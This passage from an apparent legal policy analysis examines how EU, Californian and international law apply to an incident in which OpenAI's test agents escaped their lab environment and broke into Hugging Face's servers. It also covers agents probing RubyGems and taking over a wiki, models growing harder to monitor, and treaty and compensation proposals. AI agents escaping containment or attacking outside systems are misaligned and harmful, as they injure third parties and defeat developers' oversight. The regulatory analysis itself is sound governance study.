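Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, and OpenAI describes its prototype in very similar terms. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

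The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. But OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside one.

The Commission takes a broader view. One of its officials told Euronews anonymously that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to that of a virus from a laboratory.

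The effects in Europe would probably give the EU jurisdiction to make such a rule, but it is less clear that the EU has made one. A model that breaks into a company's servers has not been offered to anyone, so it is hard to say that its developer placed it on the market. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

The Commission has a better argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol has been released in Europe, so the Act requires OpenAI to secure it and report serious incidents. If Sol was already on sale when the test took place, the exemption for testing before release does not cover it. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use. The Commission could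 argue that OpenAI failed to do this because it could not contain its own test. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased prototype did most of the damage, so the outcome may depend on how much Sol contributed.

Even if the Act applies, OpenAI could object to a fine for what it did in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines began. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined how OpenAI managed the risk from August onwards.

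Developers also use unreleased models internally, for example to write code. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to be more capable than public ones, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards. Under the Act's preamble, a model that a company uses only for internal processes does not count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to providing a product to others or affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to run part of its chatbot service might therefore come under the Act, but one that used the model only for research probably would not.

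### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025) reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so it does not clearly qualify.

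The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, deals more directly with such an event. It gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report other serious harm (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). It also requires them to reassess their safety frameworks after serious incidents or near misses that suggest the risks are no longer acceptable (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). The Act itself does not mention near misses.

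OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI's report does not settle whether the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

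OpenAI has been less forthcoming about other incidents. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no report about its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. The outside researchers who revealed the activity said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which agents took over a German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis writes that the Commission confirmed a report in early September, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed one.

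California's SB 53 applies whether or not a model has been released, but it requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Three of the four categories require physical injury or damage on a very large scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

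Arnold and Llerena think the break-in may meet parts of this definition but probably not all of it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available, and the limited damage makes it hard to show an increased risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, though New York's law had not yet taken effect.

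Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. The law separately requires summaries of risks from internal use, but this requirement does not limit how developers test.

### The Commission's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests in October. On 9 October Virkkunen told the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, that in its first requests to leading developers the Commission had also asked whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape.

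In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. A spokesperson quoted by Uuk said the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about effects in the EU matters because the Commission's broad reading of the Act depends on such effects. The question about changes in practice could help the Commission build a case based on conduct that occurred after its power to impose fines began. OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong reason to answer even if they think their tests were exempt, because the AI Office also supervises the models they sell in Europe.

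On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

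### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims: that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety and security.

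A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Ten Californian cities and counties sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance, and the makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. A public nuisance claim does not require a product to be on sale, so OpenAI cannot defeat one merely by showing that the model was a prototype.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from unlawful ones. Press accounts do not mention SB 53, though they do not list every claim in the 31-page filing. The general laws may also suit the state better, because SB 53's penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If OpenAI had to change how it tests models, that could affect the models it sells everywhere.

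The state must still prove its case. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he called it one of 80 known incidents. The state's argument is stronger because a security tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen an attack like this before; Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "unprecedented". OpenAI could also argue that a break-in at a few companies did not harm the public at large, which is why the state stresses the continuing danger. The company says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

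As a home authority, California can get evidence that the AI Office may struggle to obtain. It can subpoena internal messages and test records, and question engineers under oath in the city where many of them work. If OpenAI disobeyed an order to change its practices, a judge could hold it in contempt and impose a fine, which the state could collect from the company's nearby assets.

California had also obtained security commitments from OpenAI before the break-in. They were part of a binding agreement under which Bonta helped clear the company's restructuring in 2025, and they included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee's records could show what OpenAI knew about the risk.

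Other American authorities have less direct influence over the company. Attorneys general from 15 states, including Texas and Florida, wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter cannot force OpenAI to stop. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel answers, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October.

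Hacking laws also apply whether or not a model has been released, but they usually require that a person knowingly entered a system without permission. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Delangue later said Hugging Face saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A legal non-profit has nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue also sought a remedy directly from OpenAI, asking for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences.

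| Rule | What brings it into play | How it fits the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for model providers | Placing a model on the EU market | Disputed, because one model was a prototype and the other a product |
| SB 53 incident reports | A short list of serious incidents, before or after release | Doubtful, because the damage was limited |
| SB 53 summaries of internal risk | A large developer's own use of its models | Relevant to the risk, but the law requires only a summary |
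| California's nuisance and deception laws | Danger to the public or misleading statements | No release needed, but the state must prove its claims |
| Hacking laws | Usually a person who knowingly enters a system without permission | Difficult if nobody at OpenAI intended the attack |

### Sharing evidence and findings

The Commission and California are asking OpenAI for some of the same information, but neither can simply get it from the other. SB 53 does not list foreign governments as recipients of its confidential reports. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The article refers to the regulatory authorities of "third countries", so it is unclear whether California could sign one itself or would need the federal government to do so.

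The Commission can still read whatever becomes public in the Californian case, including trial testimony. A federal statute also allows American courts to order people in their district to provide evidence for a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the European Commission could count as a tribunal when it handled a competition complaint. Courts may refuse such requests. The Commission said in *Intel* that it did not want the help, but it might want help obtaining test records in San Francisco.

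A finding by one authority would not bind the other. If a Californian court decided that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, the Commission could use the judgment as evidence but would still have to show a breach of the AI Act. A Commission decision could likewise serve as evidence in California. Within the United States, however, courts sometimes prevent a company from rearguing an issue it has already lost at a full trial. A settlement without an admission would not have this effect.

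A penalty in California would not necessarily protect OpenAI from one in Europe. The European Court of Justice held in 2006 that the European Commission did not have to reduce a cartel fine even though American authorities had already punished the same company.

### The same break-in by a developer out of reach

If the agents had belonged to a developer with no customers in California or the EU, and with all its staff, computers and money in a country that has no law on advanced models, the authorities might never have learned who was responsible. Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI then identified itself. A developer with no business in California or the EU would have had less reason to come forward.

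If investigators did identify the developer, a Californian court would first have to decide whether the developer had enough contacts with the state. Courts often ask whether a defendant aimed its conduct at the state, which is hard to show if the agents chose the target themselves. Even if California won, it would need a foreign court to enforce the order, and courts are much less willing to enforce orders to change a business's practices than orders to pay damages.

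The EU would have a weaker case than it has against OpenAI, because the developer would have no model on the European market. The EU could rely only on the Commission's argument about effects, and a fine would be as hard to collect as those against Clearview. Threatening to close the European market would put no pressure on a company that did not sell there.

The developer's own government could still investigate or prosecute. American authorities could also pressure its suppliers, as they do with Chinese developers that need advanced chips. If the developer rented its computers from an American cloud company, that company could hand over records and cut off the service. If it owned its chips and no longer needed foreign suppliers, California and the EU would mostly depend on its government's willingness to help.

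## Proposals for coordinating overlapping authorities

California and the EU can do little about a developer whose home government refuses to help them. Under some proposals, governments would promise this help in advance. Others are meant to keep authorities that already have power over a developer from duplicating or contradicting each other. All of these proposals are difficult because governments disagree about what AI companies should be allowed to do. According to one line of legal theory, governments should stop trying to end that disagreement.

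### Berman's argument for managing conflict

In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2007), the American law professor Paul Schiff Berman argued that conflict between legal orders is unavoidable because people belong to several communities at once, and what someone does in one place can affect people in many others. Each affected community will want to apply its own rules.

One of Berman's main examples is a French case from 2000. A Paris court claimed jurisdiction over Yahoo because the company's American auction site gave people in France access to Nazi memorabilia, in breach of French law. Yahoo answered that the US Constitution protected material uploaded in the United States. Berman points out that both sides could complain of overreach, since French law affects an American website if France may act, and American free-speech law determines what people in France can see if it may not.

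Strict territorial claims do not settle such a case, because the sale takes place both inside and outside France. Judges who look for a single location rely on arbitrary details, such as where a company keeps its servers. A powerful country can ignore other countries' rules for a while, but it may lose their cooperation when it needs help.

Uniform world law would be more predictable and cheaper to follow, as Berman accepts. But countries' differences have deep historical roots, and there is no agreed way to decide whose rule should become universal. Treaty negotiators work slowly and mostly write down what their countries already agree on. Countries can also converge without a treaty, through the Brussels effect, but then the jurisdiction with the largest market tends to set the rule. Berman similarly worries that universal law may silence weaker communities.

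Berman also thinks that overlap can be useful. Different rules let countries experiment, and a person whose claim fails before one authority may be able to try another. Berman therefore concludes that law should offer procedures through which opponents can keep dealing with each other without agreeing on substance. An authority should defer to another's rules where it can, and give its reasons when it cannot.

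Berman argues only that the value of pluralism should always carry some weight, and does not say which authority should win a given dispute.

### What the procedures look like

Berman surveys nine kinds of procedure, most of them already in use. In one, courts with no agreed ranking continually respond to each other's rulings. Germany's constitutional court has said that German courts must take account of judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but must disregard them if they contradict the German constitution. In practice the two courts rarely clash. The AI Office and California's attorney general could likewise make a habit of responding to each other's findings on OpenAI, though neither has to follow the other.

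The human rights court also gives countries discretion, called a "margin of appreciation", which is wider where European countries disagree among themselves. An AI treaty could similarly require safety tests everywhere but let each country decide what a chatbot may say about religion. It could also set minimum standards that countries may exceed, as Congress can for the states. Both arrangements suit rules about filters and features better than rules about training data.

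Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own standards for local products but admits foreign ones that meet the standards of their home country. In 1979 the European Court of Justice held that Germany had to admit a French blackcurrant liqueur that did not meet German rules, because a label was enough to protect German drinkers. A safe harbour is a compromise between two sets of rules. Berman's example is an arrangement under which American firms that met certain privacy principles could receive Europeans' data without meeting further European requirements. The same court struck down this arrangement in 2015 and its successor in 2020, because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. A third version dates from 2023.

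Berman would also have judges in conflict-of-laws cases give more weight to how closely the parties are tied to each community and less to physical location. In *Telnikoff v. Matusevitch* (1997), a Maryland court refused to enforce an English libel judgment between two British citizens because English law protected speech less than American law did. Berman would have enforced it, since neither man had any particular tie to the United States when the dispute arose. Congress adopted the Maryland court's position in its 2010 law on foreign libel judgments.

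Berman's approach might help the user on the reservation who took the chatbot's advice about heart medicine. A court would give less weight to who owned the land under the user's home and more to the company's dealings with a tribal citizen. But the company could reply that it had no real ties to the tribe, and Berman's test could then narrow the tribal court's power.

### Objections to Berman

A developer cannot be sure what the law requires when it must satisfy several authorities that only sometimes defer to one another. Berman concedes that businesses will want more certainty, but answers that one authority's claim to have the final say does not settle the dispute, because other communities continue to contest it. This fairly describes Europe's dispute with Clearview, but it is less persuasive where governments already want nearly the same thing, as with incident reports. A common form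 and deadline for these reports would save effort without overriding any deep difference in values.

Overlap is also expensive, and a rich company can afford more rounds of litigation than most of its opponents. A tribe that wins in its own courts may have to argue jurisdiction again in federal court, against a developer that can easily afford the legal fees. Berman acknowledges that differences of power matter, and says that overlap gives people more places to bring a claim. The record supports both points. Illinois obtained restrictions from Clearview that no European regulator did, and Canadian publishers with good lawyers kept their case against OpenAI in Ontario. But people who cannot pay for one lawsuit gain little from the right to sue in several places, so Berman's procedures would need public regulators or funding for claimants alongside them.

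Berman accepts that pluralism leaves disputes without a final decision, and says that provisional compromises "may ultimately be the best we can do". That is tolerable in a dispute over libel or the sale of liqueur, where a later court can correct a mistake, but harder to accept for open-weight models. If one country permits the release of a dangerous model, no later compromise can recall the copies. Berman's theory allows an authority to refuse to defer when the stakes are high enough, but gives it no means of stopping a release abroad. For that, governments would need an agreement with consequences for those that break it.

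### Four instruments compared

Two of the four main instruments are existing treaties, while mutual recognition and certification are still only proposals for frontier AI.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What happens on breach | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | Governments that ratify it | Governments negotiate, with no special court and no fines | China, and direct duties on developers |
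| 2019 Hague Judgments Convention | Courts of member countries | The claimant appeals in the country whose court refused | The United States and China, and most subjects of AI lawsuits |
| Mutual recognition of audits | Regulators that agree to it | A regulator stops accepting the other's audits | An agreement covering frontier models |
| Jurisdictional certification | Governments that join, and developers through them | Members restrict trade and chips | An organisation to run it, and rules for military AI |

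The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must ensure that public bodies use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, governments may apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures", which leaves them wide discretion. The convention exempts national security. By late 2025 more than a dozen countries and the EU had signed, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan, but no ratification was on record. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

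The Hague Judgments Convention has more legal force but covers few of the claims people bring against AI companies. It excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property, tax and administrative matters. It would not cover a German court's award to songwriters or a French award for misuse of someone's photograph.

The convention covers the claim for physical injury by the user in Lyon who took the wrong dose. But other members have to recognise a judgment on such a claim only if it meets one of several tests. The test for injuries requires that the act or omission that directly caused the harm occurred in the country where the court sits. The user would argue that this act was the answer shown in Lyon, while the company would argue that it was the design work in California. A claim under the subscription contract might qualify more easily. These rules do not yet apply in California, since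 the United States is not known to have ratified the convention.

Mutual recognition would mainly spare developers repeated work. Suppose the Californian company has already paid an independent auditor to check its safety framework. Under an agreement with the United States, the AI Office could accept that audit and examine only the risks it did not cover. The EU and the United States already do this for medicines. Since 2017 they have increasingly relied on each other's inspections of drug factories, after each side spent years assessing the other's inspectors.

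An AI agreement would be harder to reach because safety testing has no settled methods and the laws cover different risks. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, while the AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights. A regulator that accepts foreign audits also takes on the foreign auditors' weaknesses. If developers could choose among approved auditors in several countries, they would have a reason to pick the least demanding one.

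### Jurisdictional certification

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed the most demanding of the four instruments. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that government's laws and enforcement met a common standard. The proposal is modelled on aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation, where international bodies already review how well governments supervise their industries.

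Suppose the United States, Japan, the EU countries and some others set up such an organisation. Their standard requires a licence to train the largest models, reports of serious incidents, and inspectors who can enter data centres. Auditors visit a country where an AI developer is growing quickly, and find that the country issues no licences and that its inspectors need the developer's permission to enter data centres. The government gets a year to correct this, does nothing and loses its certificate.

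The members then apply their own laws. Their market regulators keep out products that contain the country's AI, and their export officials refuse licences for advanced chips. The organisation does not need its own police because each member acts only against importers and chip suppliers on its own territory. The members also do not need power over the developer, because they put pressure on its government.

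The pressure depends on how many members take part. Say the country sells €6 billion of AI products a year to members, and meeting the standard would cost it €1 billion a year. If every member enforces the ban, the country loses six times the cost of complying, even before the loss of chips. If members that buy €5.5 billion of those products ignore the ban, it loses only €0.5 billion and may prefer to stay uncertified. Each member is tempted to ignore the ban, because it can keep buying a cheap and useful product while the others maintain the pressure.

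Countries with few developers would have good reason to join, since they would get secure access to chips and a say in setting the standard. The United States and China have much more to lose from inspections. Without the United States, the threat to withhold chips would be weak, because American export rules cover the most advanced ones. China has its own chip industry and a large home market, so it could stay out longer than almost any other country.

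A member could also cheat and keep its certificate. It could pass good laws but enforce them only when auditors visit, or call a commercial project military, which would take the project outside the scheme. Import bans are also hard to apply to software. Airbnb, for example, runs adapted Chinese models on American servers, and a customs officer couldn't detect this from its app. Chips are easier to track than models, though people still smuggle them.

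An import ban might also conflict with trade law. Berman discusses a dispute over an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted such restrictions in principle, but objected that the United States had not given the affected countries a fair hearing. A certification scheme with published standards, notice and a right of reply would be easier to defend than a unilateral ban.

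### The talks of 2026

At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a less formal arrangement, a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. President Trump and other leaders attended. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but that the meeting produced nothing binding.

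Canada has since pressed for an international body. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed one with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to Karadeglija's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). At the UN the same day, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI. The United States was rejecting any push to regulate the technology, according to The Canadian Press's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

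On 9 November, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain signed a declaration committing them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and six other companies signed too. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a shared public repository. They also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", with independent outside evaluation.

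The declaration is not a treaty and sets no penalty for companies that break it. But regulators would need comparable results before they could accept each other's audits, so the declaration could prepare the way for mutual recognition. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories.

The largest powers were still far from agreement later that month. The United States tried to upgrade an AI alliance it leads, but Europeans opposed this (Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026)). A week later, Trump rejected global regulation while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is more encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but it does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors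 into its data centres.

The EU is again pushing for a global agreement, through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk's summary of the Financial Times, Virkkunen cites the Hugging Face break-in as one reason for an agreement, because such incidents are often international and likely to recur. The G7 is small enough to agree quickly but leaves out China, while the G20 and the UN include China but also many other governments that could dilute the text.

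Canada calls its proposed body a Technology Stability Board. *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon described the need for one as urgent on 3 December. European campaigners and two members of the European Parliament have asked EU leaders to support it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, led from 2011 to 2018. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on standards and review how members apply them. Its decisions have no legal force until national authorities act on them.

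An AI board on that model could be useful fairly soon, for instance by circulating a warning about escaped agents to every regulator concerned. Governments that refuse a treaty might still join the board because it would not bind them, but that also means it could do little about a member that ignored its standards.

### Paying people who are harmed

Better coordination between regulators would not by itself compensate people harmed by AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines how other dangerous industries pay for harm that crosses borders. Tran chooses not to design an institution for AI, but identifies rules that such an institution could use.

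The treaties on nuclear accidents are the most developed model. Under them, the operator of a reactor must pay even if it was not at fault, a rule known as strict liability. Victims can claim only against the operator, not its suppliers, and normally in the country where the accident happened. Lawyers call this channelling. Payment under the Paris Convention comes in layers of at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member countries together.

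Suppose a similar treaty covered AI agents, and they caused €1.3 billion of damage in several countries. The developer's insurer would pay the first €700 million, the developer's government the next €500 million, and all the treaty's members together the last €100 million. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside the model or choose among a dozen courts.

For smaller injuries, Tran draws on the no-fault schemes set up for Covid-19 vaccines, which paid people in countries with weak courts without requiring proof that a manufacturer had been careless. A similar fund could pay the users in Lyon and Arizona on the same terms, and neither would have to enforce a judgment in California.

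Channelling is difficult for AI because it is unclear who corresponds to the operator. A nuclear reactor has one operator with large assets. A medical chatbot may come from a small firm in South-East Asia that adapted an American open-weight model. That firm may be unable to pay, and the American developer may never have heard of the firm. The place of the accident is also uncertain. If it is where the developer tested or trained the model, French victims would have to claim in California, and if it is where people suffered harm, there may be 50 such places.

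Tran also doubts that governments should bear as much of the cost as they do for vaccines. AI companies develop their products mainly for profit, so public money could cover their losses while shareholders keep the gains. A fund paid for by developers would avoid most of this problem, but developers in countries outside the treaty would not contribute. The two main nuclear treaties have had such gaps. They operated separately until the late 1980s, and China belongs to neither.

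### Whose law a model should follow

The proposals so far concern what people and governments should do, while researchers on legal alignment study how to design AI systems that themselves act within the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and notes that a designer must decide which country's law the system should follow. The options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects live.

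Sometimes an AI agent can comply with all the overlapping laws at once. Suppose a shopkeeper in Lyon asks an agent to email an offer to people in the United States and Canada. American federal law generally allows a first commercial email without consent if the recipient can opt out of later ones, while Canadian law normally requires consent beforehand. The agent can apply each recipient's law or follow the Canadian rule for everyone.

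Other requests involve a true conflict. A lawyer in California might tell an agent to collect documents in Shanghai for an American lawsuit, but Chinese law forbids this without official approval. No setting in the agent can satisfy both countries. The agent should be designed to stop and refer the matter to the lawyer, who can ask the American judge for guidance or apply for permission in China.

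A fixed rule can also give bad results. If the server's location determined the applicable law, a company could change which law applied by moving its computers. Using the developer's location would apply American law to most of the world. Using the location of the people affected could block lawful requests, though it seems fairer. If a Thai student in Lyon asked for help with a satire about Thailand's king, this rule could apply Thai law, which punishes insults to the king with up to 15 years in prison. A model that followed Thai law would refuse the request, even though it is lawful in France.

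Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed system must not carry out laws that support slavery or genocide, but they find the less extreme cases difficult. A system that chose which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law. International human rights could serve as a common minimum, though governments disagree about what those rights require. Legislators also write many laws assuming that officials will enforce them only partly. A model that strictly obeyed the laws of every country connected to a request could be more restrictive than any of those countries' legislatures intended.

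Kolt and colleagues list legislators, courts, developers and users as groups that could choose which country's law a model follows. Developers are in the best position to do it now, because they write the model's instructions and can have it look up local rules. But a judge who applies foreign law gives reasons that the parties can challenge on appeal, while a student who receives a refusal may never learn that the model was following Thai law. Kolt and colleagues therefore want outside researchers to be able to see which country's law a developer has told its system to follow.
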